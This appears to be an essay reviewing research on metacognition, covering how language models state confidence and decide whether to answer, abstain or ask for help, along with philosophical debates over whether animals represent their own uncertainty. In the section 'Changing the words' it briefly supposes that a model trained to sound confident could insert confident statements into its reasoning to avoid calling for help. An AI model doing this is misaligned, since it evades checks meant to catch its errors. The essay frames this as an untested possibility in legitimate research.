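*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured the effects of wording and threshold separately in 12 versions of four open models, taken from different stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold t and a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% is equivalent to a penalty of 3 in RiskEval, because 3/(1 + 3)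 = 0.75.

At this threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with this line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions.

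The models' stated confidence had little to do with these choices. A model that acted on its stated confidence would always answer when that confidence was above the threshold and never when it was below. These models answered only about 6 percentage points more often above the threshold than below it, and even this difference was not statistically detectable when the answers were graded a different way.

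The models may have had poor estimates of their own accuracy, so Moon tried giving them the probability. He showed them one of their own answers, told them, for example, that it had an 80% chance of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On his measure of responsiveness, where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. These models evidently can't apply a threshold reliably even when they don't have to judge their own confidence.

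Larger models seem to do better. GPT-4o responded to thresholds in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, and Moon cites a study in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. Even so, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. To use confidence for control, a model therefore has to have a usable estimate of its accuracy, understand that it may decline to answer, and adjust its caution to the stakes.

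Training a model to decide whether to answer or abstain doesn't guarantee that it will learn the rule for deciding. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on decisions at two thresholds. It didn't respond consistently to thresholds that weren't in its training, and it stopped abstaining when he added a single line to the prompt. When he trained it on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its choices about which questions to answer still often differed from the rule's.

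### Acting on confidence without stating it

A model might act on its confidence better than it can describe it, as the typists did when they slowed down after their own errors. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this on models released between early 2024 and August 2025, using two games that don't ask for a confidence report.

In the Delegate Game, the model has a teammate and has seen how accurate the teammate was on earlier questions. For each new question, the model can answer or pass it to the teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A good strategy is to pass the questions the model is least sure of.

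Ackerman measured the correlation between whether a model had answered a question correctly in an earlier test and whether it later chose to answer that question, after removing the effect of visible clues such as topic and length. Many models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was 0.3. When he used the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities instead of its earlier accuracy, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

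The models often relied more on how hard a question looked than on how unsure they were. Several were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer too often, so a model's training may affect how readily it uses a confidence signal it has.

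Bahrami and colleagues judged human pairs by whether they beat their better member. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team met this standard, beating both the model and the teammate working alone by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams did much worse than their better member.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it answered earlier, but not its answer. It is told the answer was wrong and must choose a different one, so it has to work out what it would have said. A model may also change its answer just because the prompt has changed. To control for this, Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the model was told its response had been "lost in transmission".

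Many models changed their answers more often after hearing that they were wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. Some may have used other strategies, such as making their choices more random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models for which Ackerman could rule out the alternatives he considered on both sets of multiple-choice questions. This game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, not whether it knows how reliable the answer is. Models that did well at it didn't always do well at delegating, so the two abilities may be separate.

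Ackerman's experiments are better evidence for control than a model's description of its confidence, because models can learn from human writing how an uncertain person talks. The experiments show that this control was weak in the models he tested. Newer models may do better.

### Changing the words

The experiments described so far don't show whether stating confidence affects a model's behaviour, because none of them changed the statement. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) changed it in models that reason in writing and can either answer a question or call a tool for help. They stopped each model just before it finished reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to what it had written. The model could then continue reasoning before deciding whether to answer or call the tool.

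In all 18 combinations of nine open models and two question sets, the model called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so its wording must have caused the difference.

But the sentences were little better than chance at changing the right decisions. The ideal model would call the tool only for questions it couldn't answer alone. A median of 42% of the changed decisions ended up matching this ideal, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random.

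This figure can be below 50% because the models could usually answer without help. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions alone, and a sentence expressing doubt makes it call the tool for a random 20 that it would otherwise have answered. It will need help with about 6 of them, and the other 14 calls will be unnecessary. A model that weighed the sentence against its own assessment would have ignored the doubt on many of those 14.

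These results show that a statement of confidence can control what a model does next, even if the statement is false. So a model that has learned to sound confident could make itself less likely to ask for help by writing such statements while it reasons. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers wrote the statements. It also doesn't show that the models understood the statements as descriptions of themselves, since they may have taken "I do not feel confident" as a hint to use the tool.

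A model's internal confidence may limit how much the words in its reasoning affect what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was choosing moves on a grid. At 240 points in its reasoning, researchers inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The more strongly the model already favoured its first choice, the less likely the sentence was to change it (a correlation of −0.42). This is partly because models become more certain as they reason, and the sentence had less effect later on. The correlation was weaker (−0.18) but still significant after controlling for this. The inserted sentence was about the grid, not the model's confidence, so the experiment addresses a slightly different question.

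Asking a model to state its confidence can also change its behaviour. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models faced repeated attempts to talk them out of their answers. When the researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, the models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen 2.5-72B, resistance fell in every condition, by 6 to 25 points. By contrast, some research suggests that people hold on to an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly.

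The written rating may have weakened the model's resistance, for instance by reminding it in the next round that it had been unsure. Or the request for a rating may have made it treat the question as open to doubt. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to replace the model's rating with a higher or lower one. Saxena and Upadhyay came closer to this, but they inserted a general statement of confidence instead of editing the model's own rating.

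### Training the talk

Developers can also train a model to express its confidence differently and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes training a model to express confidence well from rewarding its decision to answer or say "I don't know".

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that aims only to make a model's wording match its internal uncertainty. The paper reports that the method narrowed the gap between the two without changing what the model believed. This suggests that developers can improve how a model communicates its uncertainty without changing its beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the model then acts more cautiously when it is unsure.

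Some training in how models express confidence does affect their behaviour. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to convince a listener only when the models were right, and the models also began to say "I don't know" more often. That training involved questions and answers, so the models might have learned something about when to decline.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect from training almost unrelated to answering questions in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned reactions that someone who felt incapable might have, and another learned reactions to the same events from someone who felt capable.

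The researchers then gave both versions multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The two versions got about the same number right when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was added, the "incapable" version was much more likely to choose it, and did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often even on questions that both versions could answer correctly. It was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up when told that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong.

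This probably wasn't because the model had learned to repeat a phrase. Only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions contained "I don't know". Models trained to feel worthless had seen that phrase 5 times, but the difference between them and models trained to feel worthy was smaller. In most cases, describing the belief in the prompt had a similar effect without any training.

These models became less likely to answer questions they could answer correctly, so their added doubt did not improve their control. The comparison also does not separate the effect of making one version more cautious from the effect of making the other bolder.

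The effect doesn't depend on the model writing about itself before it decides, because the researchers measured the probability of each option without letting the model generate text. Training how the model talks about itself must therefore have changed the internal state that its decisions depend on. If training for listeners can do this by accident, developers can't assume that changing how a model talks about itself will leave its decisions unchanged.

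## Must a mind represent itself in order to monitor its own confidence?

The rats that gave up waiting and the typists who slowed down after their errors acted on their uncertainty without describing it. Philosophers disagree about whether animals and people in such cases represent their own uncertainty or only respond to it. They argue mostly about experiments in which an animal may decline a hard question. These experiments concern how the animal controls its own behavior, since it isn't communicating its uncertainty to anyone. They also bear on what a report like "I'm not sure" could be built from.

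Suppose a monkey has to touch one key if a cloud of dots is dense and another if it is sparse. A right answer earns food and a wrong one brings a delay. A third key skips the trial, which brings less food than a right answer but avoids the delay. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, reports that rhesus macaques and dolphins use such a key sensibly, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons can't or won't. When a macaque skips a cloud close to the borderline, does it know that it is unsure?

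The word "metacognition" leaves this question open. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, points out that the prefix can suggest something "about" ordinary cognition or something "above" it. If metacognition has to be about cognition, a monkey needs thoughts about its own mind to have it. If it only has to be above cognition, one process that monitors and adjusts another may be enough.

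### Monitoring by feeling

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks the monkey monitors its uncertainty without representing its own mental states. She distinguishes analytic metacognition, in which people judge their own minds using concepts such as belief and memory, from procedural metacognition, which is know-how and needs no such concepts.

Procedural metacognition works through what Proust calls noetic feelings, such as the feeling of knowing a name, of being right, or of being unsure. In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, she argues that every feeling comes from a comparison between how things are going and how the creature expected them to go. The feeling is good or bad, strong or weak, and pushes the creature towards some action. The monkey's evidence about the dots usually builds up quickly. On this trial it builds up slowly and points both ways, so the monkey has an unpleasant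 feeling that inclines it to skip. Such feelings are hard to argue away, just as a visual illusion persists after we learn the truth and anger persists after we learn that there was nothing to be angry about.

Her model of the mechanism has two parts, which she calls accumulators. One collects evidence for "dense" and for "sparse", and the monkey answers when either side is far enough ahead. The other uses the monkey's record of success to adjust how far ahead that has to be. Suppose the monkey answers whenever one side leads by 10 units of evidence. If it keeps getting such trials wrong, the second accumulator might raise the requirement to 12. If it almost never gets them wrong, the accumulator might lower the requirement to 8. On the borderline trial, "dense" leads by only 4, so the monkey skips.

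Proust denies that noetic feelings are metarepresentations, that is, representations of other representations as such. One reason is that she thinks a feeling about a state of memory would have to include the concept of memory. Animals that show no sign of having that concept can still monitor their memories well, so their feelings can't have this kind of content.

She also thinks these feelings aren't metarepresentations, because they don't track the content of a memory. Someone who can't recall a name may strongly feel that they know it, even when the fragments that come to mind are wrong. Proust concludes in *How does metacognition work?* that the brain predicts success from the activity that the search sets off, including how soon the activity starts, how strong it is and how coherent, without inspecting the memory's content. Philosophers call whatever carries a content its "vehicle",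 as ink is the vehicle of a written sentence, and Proust thinks noetic feelings reflect the vehicle.

Langland-Hassan objects that the two-accumulator model describes a computation, which could in principle run on something other than neurons, so the second accumulator can't be representing neural properties as such. Proust can avoid this objection if the relevant properties are features of processing in general. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) gives examples such as how long an answer takes to come and how many alternatives a question brings to mind. Any system that answers questions could have these features.

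The argument from animals has a weaker premise, that nothing can represent a memory without having the concept of memory. The philosopher Nicholas Shea denies this.

### Two explanations without self-monitoring

Peter Carruthers has long argued that skipping a trial requires only first-order states, which are about the world and not about the mind. The monkey has a belief of a certain strength about the dots, and desires for food and against delay. Suppose it takes the cloud to be dense with a probability of 55%. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and skipping 0.2, answering "dense" is worth

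0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.10

which is less than 0.2, so the monkey should skip. Everything in this calculation concerns dots, food and delays. The 55% is the strength of the monkey's belief, but the monkey doesn't need a further belief about that strength.

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers rejects explanations that rely on simple association, such as the idea that the monkey has merely learned a habit. He distinguishes executive control, in which a creature deliberately manages its thinking, from metarepresentation, and thinks researchers should look for each separately. Animals could have a good deal of executive control and no metarepresentation.

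Carruthers can also accept that the monkey feels bad about the trial. He and Brendan Ritchie have suggested that such a feeling is about the chance of missing a reward, not the chance of making a mistake. He treats curiosity similarly, as a basic attitude of questioning. A tourist who asks a guide "What's that bird?" wants to know about the bird and needn't think about the guide's knowledge or her own.

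Josef Perner, a developmental psychologist, suggests that the monkey judges the trial to be difficult. This judgement depends on the monkey's abilities, but "this room is hot" also depends on the speaker's body, and nobody would count that as a remark about the speaker's mind. Langland-Hassan calls this Perner's challenge.

The challenge is hard to meet because knowledge of one's own knowledge seems to add little. Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, give the example of a meeting. To predict whether you will come, I have to consider whether you know about it, but to predict whether I will come, I only have to know about it myself. Chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-olds look into a set of tubes more often when they haven't seen which one holds the reward. Perner and Dienes ask what the chimpanzees and children would gain by knowing that they don't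 know, since simply not knowing could be enough to make them look.

### What the experiments rule out

Experiments have made some simpler explanations unlikely. A monkey that has to touch the longest of nine lines could learn to press the skip key whenever the two longest look alike, without judging its own confidence. Researchers therefore switch to a new kind of task after training, and some monkeys immediately use the key sensibly there too, so they can't be relying on what the lines looked like. Robert Hampton has proposed seven conditions for such experiments, including that skipping must improve the animal's results and must not depend on cues in the environment or on the animal noticing its own hesitation.

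Proust also cites an experiment in which monkeys couldn't skip trials. They collected tokens on a screen by judging whether displays were sparse or dense, and one mistake lost them all their tokens. After seeing each display, they could cash in their tokens before answering, but this caused a delay. They mostly did so when they were likely to be wrong. Since they still had to answer, they weren't just avoiding unpleasant displays.

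That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the monkeys simply dislike hard pictures, but it doesn't answer Perner, because a monkey that judges a display to be difficult has reason to protect its tokens first. In Proust's own explanation, the animals combine the difficulty they expect with the risk of losing their tokens, and Perner could accept that.

The rats that waited for water are a stronger challenge to Perner's view. They waited longer after right choices than after wrong ones about the same mixture, so the difficulty they responded to can't have been a fixed property of the mixture. It must have depended on how each trial went for the rat. If someone found a room hot one minute and cold the next while the thermometer reading stayed the same, we would suspect a fever. But their judgement would still be about the room, even though it depended on a change in their body. Likewise, the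 rats' waiting could carry information about the rats without the rats representing themselves.

Studies of infants raise the same problem. Proust describes one in which 12- and 18-month-olds saw an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, pointed to the box they wanted. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could time how long each infant kept searching. Infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if memory strength alone drove the search, its length would depend only on the delay. But memories can vary in strength after the same delay, and a stronger one could make an infant both more accurate and more persistent, so the study does not rule out Carruthers's explanation.

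Carruthers has a harder time explaining animals that seek information for its own sake. Proust reports that some animals choose an option that tells them a few seconds early whether food is coming, even though choosing it doesn't make food more likely and leaves them with less of it. Carruthers accepts that satisfying curiosity is rewarding in itself. So the prospect of food can't explain all information-seeking, but an animal can want information without representing its own ignorance.

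In 2022, Carruthers himself defended two limited kinds of metacognition in animals. He argued that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content *unknown*, and that animals decide how much mental effort to make using a signal of how much of their mental capacity is already in use. Neither kind requires the concept of a mind, but neither provides a signal of confidence in an answer, so the monkey facing the dots could still be using first-order states alone.

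### Metarepresentation without concepts

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that brains represent their own representations, and that this requires no concepts. The argument uses a well-known signal from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. When a monkey gets juice it didn't expect, these neurons fire more than usual. When a sound has reliably predicted the juice, they respond to the sound instead, and if the juice then fails to come, they fire less than usual. They seem to signal the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected.

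Suppose a monkey expects 0.5 units of juice from pressing a lever and gets 0.8. The prediction error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the monkey's brain corrects its expectations by a tenth of each error, the new expectation is

0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53

Under Shea's strict test, a signal is a metarepresentation only if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. A remark that a price tag came from a cheap printer is about the tag but not its content, so it fails the test, whereas "that's more than it cost last week" is about the tag's content. The prediction error passes, because a signal of 0.3 is correct only if the monkey's expectation was 0.3 below what it got. The signal also works as an instruction to revise that expectation upwards.

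Shea's reading makes better sense of what the signal does than a sceptical reading in Perner's spirit. A sceptic could say that the signal is only about the juice, and means "0.3 more than this lever usually gives". Suppose the monkey's brain expects 0.5, the lever gives 0.6 on average, and this reward is 0.8. On the sceptic's reading the signal is wrong, because the reward is only 0.2 above average. But 0.3 is exactly the number the brain needs to correct its expectation.

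Shea's reasoning about dopamine signals may also apply to confidence. Proust accepts that animals learn from confidence prediction errors, which compare current confidence with an average based on earlier outcomes. If Shea is right about reward, such an error signal also represents the content of an earlier expectation. Proust's account would then contain a metarepresentation in Shea's sense, whatever she says about the feelings themselves.

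Proust and Shea disagree partly because they use "metarepresentation" differently. For Proust, a metarepresentation refers to the meaning of a proposition and uses concepts, including a concept of oneself, so a "nonconceptual metarepresentation" is impossible by definition. Shea requires only that the signal's correctness depend on another representation's content. They also disagree about what feelings do. Proust says a feeling expresses an opportunity, good or bad, and doesn't describe anything, so strictly speaking it can't misrepresent. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) instead treats these feelings as both descriptive and directive, which is close to Shea's view of prediction errors. This view more easily explains why a strong feeling of knowing a name seems mistaken when the person who has it turns out never to have known the name.

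Shea's claim that some metacognition is implicit differs from Proust's claim that some metacognition involves no metarepresentation. Shea's claim is about how a process runs, while Proust's is about what its signals represent. A process can be implicit and still use metarepresentations, as Shea thinks learning from prediction errors does. If Proust is right, a feeling of doubt can also be conscious without being a metarepresentation.

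Shea and colleagues use a looser definition of metacognition, which also covers signals of how reliable an estimate is. Such a signal might not pass Shea's stricter test, because it is debatable whether reliability is part of an estimate's content. If the monkey skips because of such a signal, it has implicit metacognition under the looser definition, even if it has no idea that it makes estimates.

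Research on human confidence gives some support to the idea that confidence signals are about the thinker's own processing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes evidence that people's confidence in an answer reflects how consistently they would give it, as well as how likely it is to be true. The more quickly and confidently people choose an answer, the more likely others are to choose it too, even if it is wrong.

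### Is metacognition then everywhere?

If monitoring without concepts is enough for metacognition, very ordinary behaviour may qualify, a consequence Perner and Dienes call "pan-metacognition". For example, the brain guides a hand towards a cup by predicting where the hand should be and correcting any error. Perner and Dienes borrow Carruthers's example of a cat that seems to gauge whether it can jump a gap. Langland-Hassan worries that swatting a fly would also qualify if nonconceptual representation of one's own states were sufficient.

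This is a bigger problem for Shea than for Proust. According to some theories, the whole brain works by reducing prediction errors. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* examines whether Shea's argument extends to these theories. It points out that they involve much more complex models than a single expected reward, and that nobody has established that the brain contains such models. If the brain does contain them and Shea's argument extends to these theories, even simple perception could involve metarepresentation.

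Proust replies that procedural metacognition controls activities whose goal is information, such as remembering or telling two things apart. The cat's judgment doesn't qualify, because the cat is assessing whether it can make the jump rather than whether it knows enough to try. She adds that metacognition produces conscious feelings, which an agent can follow or ignore. She therefore excludes the brain's automatic weighting of sight against touch, which Shea and colleagues' definition includes.

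Proust's requirement that metacognition involve conscious feelings is risky. Proust argues that monkeys' feelings are probably conscious because monkeys perform much as people do, use similar brain areas, and have to weigh confidence against reward, for which conscious feelings would provide a common measure. But people also control their behaviour without awareness, so similar performance is weak evidence of consciousness. Proust reports that Frith thinks monitoring produces conscious feelings only when they also have a social function. If Frith is right, a monkey might skip hard trials without any conscious feeling, and by Proust's criterion it wouldn't be metacognitive.

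In the discussion of *How does metacognition work?*, the novelist R. Scott Bakker raised a related problem: whether the experience of darkness is metacognitive, given that someone who slows down in a dark room is adjusting to how well they can see. Proust answered that it isn't, because darkness can simply be a cue to turn on the light, but that judging whether one has recognised something in the dark is. Bakker doubted that any experiment could separate the quality of the light from the quality of the seeing. The rat studies suggest one way. An experimenter could keep the light constant and check whether behaviour still follows the animal's own successes and errors. That would show where the information comes from, but not whether the animal takes it to be about itself.

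### From "this is hard" to "I don't know"

Langland-Hassan thinks the experiments matter for metacognition even if Perner is right about the monkey. He starts from a theory of self-knowledge that goes back to the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining instead of looking inside yourself. If you conclude that it is, you can safely say that you believe it. Alex Byrne puts this as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

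The rule doesn't explain how people know that they have no opinion. If you don't know whether it is raining in San Francisco, you can't discover this from any fact about the weather there. Langland-Hassan suggests that you discover it from how difficult you find the question when you try to answer it. The rule would then be to believe that you don't know the answer if the question is very difficult. A monkey that skips the borderline cloud has detected the difficulty, but it can't conclude that it doesn't know, because it lacks the concept of not knowing.

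| Position | Why the monkey skips | Does it represent its own state? | Is it metacognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | It only weakly believes that the dots are dense, and wants food | No | No |
| Perner | It judges the trial difficult | No | The skipping doesn't show that it is |
| Proust | Its processing goes worse than expected, which feels bad | No, but the feeling reflects how its processing is going | Yes, procedural |
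| Shea | A signal shows that its estimate is unreliable | Yes, without concepts | Yes, implicit |
| Langland-Hassan | It judges the trial difficult | No | Not alone, but it is a component of self-knowledge |

Some experiments with children fit this proposal. In one that Proust describes, three- to five-year-olds' confidence reports matched their decisions to skip questions, but the experimenters had first taught them which words went with feeling unsure. In another, three-year-olds skipped questions sensibly without this training, and how well they did so was unrelated to their understanding of false beliefs. In a third, three-and-a-half-year-olds rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right. The children seem to have had a usable signal before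 they could report it, and the training in the first experiment may have taught them how to report it.

Langland-Hassan's rule needs refining, though. *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions* (2014) presents Jérôme Dokic's argument that looking outward can't explain how people attribute a state to themselves when its content is out of reach. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, there is no name to consider. The rule partly avoids this objection because it applies to the question instead of the answer. But the question is difficult at that moment, so by the rule you should believe that you don't know the name, when you rightly feel that you do. Proust's feelings of knowing could supply what is missing, by indicating whether to keep trying when a question is difficult.

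Proust considers this outward-looking route too shallow to count as real self-knowledge. Langland-Hassan asks what deeper self-knowledge would allow anyone to do. Proust mentions resisting impulses and rejecting what conflicts with one's values, but a creature could do both with strong enough competing desires. Langland-Hassan would like to see a nonverbal test that a creature could pass only by using analytic metacognition, and he knows of none.

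The best candidate for such an ability may be correcting a feeling after working out where it came from. An anagram looks easy to someone who already knows the solution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which people judged which anagrams others would find easy. When they were doing a second task at the same time, they could no longer correct for already knowing some of the solutions. That correction seems to require a thought like "this looks easy only because I've seen the answer", which is about one's own knowledge as well as the anagram. But the participants could all talk, so the experiment isn't the wordless test that Langland-Hassan asked for.

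## What follows if a model's confidence statement is read as procedural metacognition?

Suppose a language model answers a question and adds "90% sure". It can then submit the answer or say "I don't know", and it says "I don't know". A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model really has a 90% chance of being right, submitting is worth, on average,

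0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points

so declining looks like a mistake. If a wrong answer lost 19 points, submitting would be worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, and declining would be sensible. The statement and the decision conflict only because the stakes are low.

When a model's "90% sure" is mistaken, the kind of error depends on what kind of statement it is. It could be a description of the model's own state, a readout from a monitoring process, a commitment to stand by the answer, or a conventional phrase. Reading it as procedural metacognition means treating it as a readout, which the model could produce without any concept of a mind.

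### Four ways to read "90% sure"

If a confidence statement describes the model's own state, "90% sure" is about the model, just as "I have a headache" is about the speaker. It is false if the model isn't 90% confident, even if 90% of the answers it marks this way are right. The state should guide behaviour, so a model trying to score points should submit the answer. The state shouldn't depend on who is listening, but it may change if the model switches to another answer. Steering the state should change both the statement and the decision to submit.

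On this reading, a model's confidence statement is a readout, like the number on a thermometer. Processing an answer leaves some trace in the model, such as how well the answer fits the question, and training has tied words to that trace. One wrong answer marked "90%" doesn't show that the readout is faulty, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. The readout is faulty if its numbers track success badly across many answers. The model's decision about what to do with an answer will agree with the number only if the same trace drives both.

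Read as a commitment, "90% sure" resembles "I'm certain" from a speaker who stakes their reputation on a claim. If the model says this and then declines to submit its answer, that is a defect whether or not the answer was right, because it breaks the commitment. A high number should predict that the model will submit the answer and resist being talked out of it. The number should fall when mistakes have worse consequences with a particular audience.

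People end letters to the tax office with "Yours sincerely" by convention. Nobody accuses them of lying, but the phrase would be out of place in a note to a spouse. If a model's "90% sure" is also a convention, its use should vary with the audience and the language, and hardly at all with the answer.

| | Description | Readout | Commitment | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it defective | The model isn't in that state | The number tracks success badly | The model drops the answer without a new reason | The phrase doesn't suit the occasion |
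| Later action | The model submits, if it is trying to score | The model submits if the same signal drives the decision | The model submits | The phrase predicts nothing |
| New audience | The state stays the same | The scale may shift, but discrimination shouldn't | The number falls if mistakes cost more | The phrase changes |
| Different answer | The number follows the model's confidence in the new answer | The number follows the quality of the new answer | The model resists switching after a high number | The number stays about the same |
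| Steering internal confidence | Number and decision move together | The number moves, and the decision may not | Both move, if steering changes readiness to submit | The number stays the same |

None of these accounts fits all the evidence. Models change their confidence statements with the role they play and the language they write in, as we would expect if the statements followed a convention. But when researchers swapped activations between trials, Gemma's ratings changed even though the question and answer stayed the same, which suggests that the ratings are a readout of the model's internal state.

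The link between ratings and later decisions is more consistent with a commitment. Kumaran also used stated confidence and token-probability confidence together to predict both correctness and the model's decisions. When predicting correctness, stated confidence uniquely contributed a median of 2% of what the measures explained. When predicting whether the model would submit, the better of two rating scales uniquely contributed a median of 34%.

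The ratings, though, track only a readiness to submit, and a person can be ready to do something without having promised anyone to do it. In Gemma 4, this readiness looks almost like a yes-or-no state. Its answers fell into two clumps along the direction in its activations that best separated submitted answers from withheld ones. The smaller clump held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma later withheld 15.3%. If this state produces the confidence rating, a rating of "90%" is more precise than the state itself. However, Kumaran chose the direction because it separated the two groups, which may exaggerate the split.

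The readings can also be true at the same time. When a witness in court says "I'm 90% sure", she describes her state, draws on a feeling, stakes her credibility and uses a familiar phrase.

### Is there a state to describe?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine what researchers mean when they say that a model is confident. They conclude that researchers mean literally that the model has a degree of belief, which philosophers call a "credence". They also conclude that models may plausibly have credences, but that current methods may fail to measure them.

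They consider two ways in which the claims might not be literal. First, researchers might be using "confidence" as shorthand for token probabilities. But a token probability concerns which word comes next, while researchers describe models as confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is a claim about a film. Second, researchers might just want useful numbers, whether or not the numbers reflect anything in the model. But many researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model's confidence can differ from the number it gives.

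Whether models have credences depends partly on what credences are. Some economists treat them as summaries of consistent choices. Keeling and Street think researchers mean something stronger, an internal state that helps to cause behaviour. Probes offer some evidence that models have such states, since they can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and the state it detects might not come in degrees, as credences do.

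Later steering experiments strengthen the case that some confidence-like state helps to cause behaviour, but they don't rule out that this state is a desire rather than a belief. A state that is a much better predictor of whether a model will submit an answer than of whether the answer is right looks at least as much like a preference for submitting as like a belief.

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that printed numbers reveal them. A model picks each token partly at random, so "90%" may be only one of several numbers it could have printed. Asking many times helps, but the results depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the model gives option k a score x_k, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

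p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

Suppose a model can answer only "90%", with a score of 2, or "60%", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it prints "90%" on 73% of attempts, compared with 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The user chooses the temperature, so it can't be part of the model's belief. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. But they know of no mechanism that guarantees the resulting pattern of answers reflects a credence.

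They find token probabilities no easier to interpret. When someone asks whether Fincher directed the film, the probability of "Yes" leaves out other ways to say yes, such as "sure" and "absolutely". A researcher can add those in and ignore irrelevant words such as "triangle". But "probably" and "unsure" are relevant, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of writing "Yes" with a 12% chance of writing "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

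These problems matter most if "90% sure" describes a credence, because the model must then have one. If the statement is instead a readout, it only has to track the model's success, and the randomness is ordinary measurement noise, which a researcher can reduce by averaging.

### Judging the statement like an instrument

Users of an instrument want to know how reliable it is, and under what conditions. If 64 of every 100 answers a model marks "90% sure" are right, a user can treat the mark as meaning 64%. This corrects the reading, though it wouldn't make a false description true. The user would have to measure accuracy again for each kind of question, since the same phrase can go with quite different accuracy on another dataset.

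An instrument also needs enough distinct readings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a finding that over 78% of models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers. It measures confidence by the share of a listener's uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes. If a proportion p of answers are right, the uncertainty about any one answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

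Ada, Ben and Cleo each got 60 of 100 questions right, so a listener starts with H(0.6) ≈ 0.97 bits of uncertainty per answer. Ben's two ratings leave an average of

½ · H(0.8) + ½ · H(0.4) ≈ 0.85 bits

and so remove about 13% of the uncertainty. Ada's constant 60% removes none, and Cleo's ratings remove all of it. Like AUROC, the measure ignores the face value of the numbers, so Cleo's overconfidence doesn't count against her.

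It is now less puzzling that a model can write "90% sure" and then decline to submit its answer. The two signals conflict, as when a car's fuel gauge reads full while its low-fuel light is on. This need not mean the model is lying, and the task is to find out which signal to trust. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "90% sure". It submits 80, of which 60 are right, and declines to submit 20, of which 8 are right. Someone who sees only the statement should expect the answer to be right 68% of the time, while someone who also sees the model decline should expect 40%.

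Good decisions don't show that a model's stated confidence is reliable. A model could withhold exactly its wrong answers while writing "90% sure" after every answer. The probe predicted Gemma 4's decisions with an AUROC of 0.94, while the model's ratings and token probabilities combined reached about 0.82. Much of the information behind the decisions is therefore missing from its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues similarly describe observable confidence measures as noisy, partial readouts of richer internal states. A high score in the Delegate Game, which requires no confidence report, is likewise no reason to trust what a model writes about itself. Stated confidence can still be useful when a model decides badly, since a simple program sometimes made better use of models' stated confidence than the models did.

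### Reports without a self-concept

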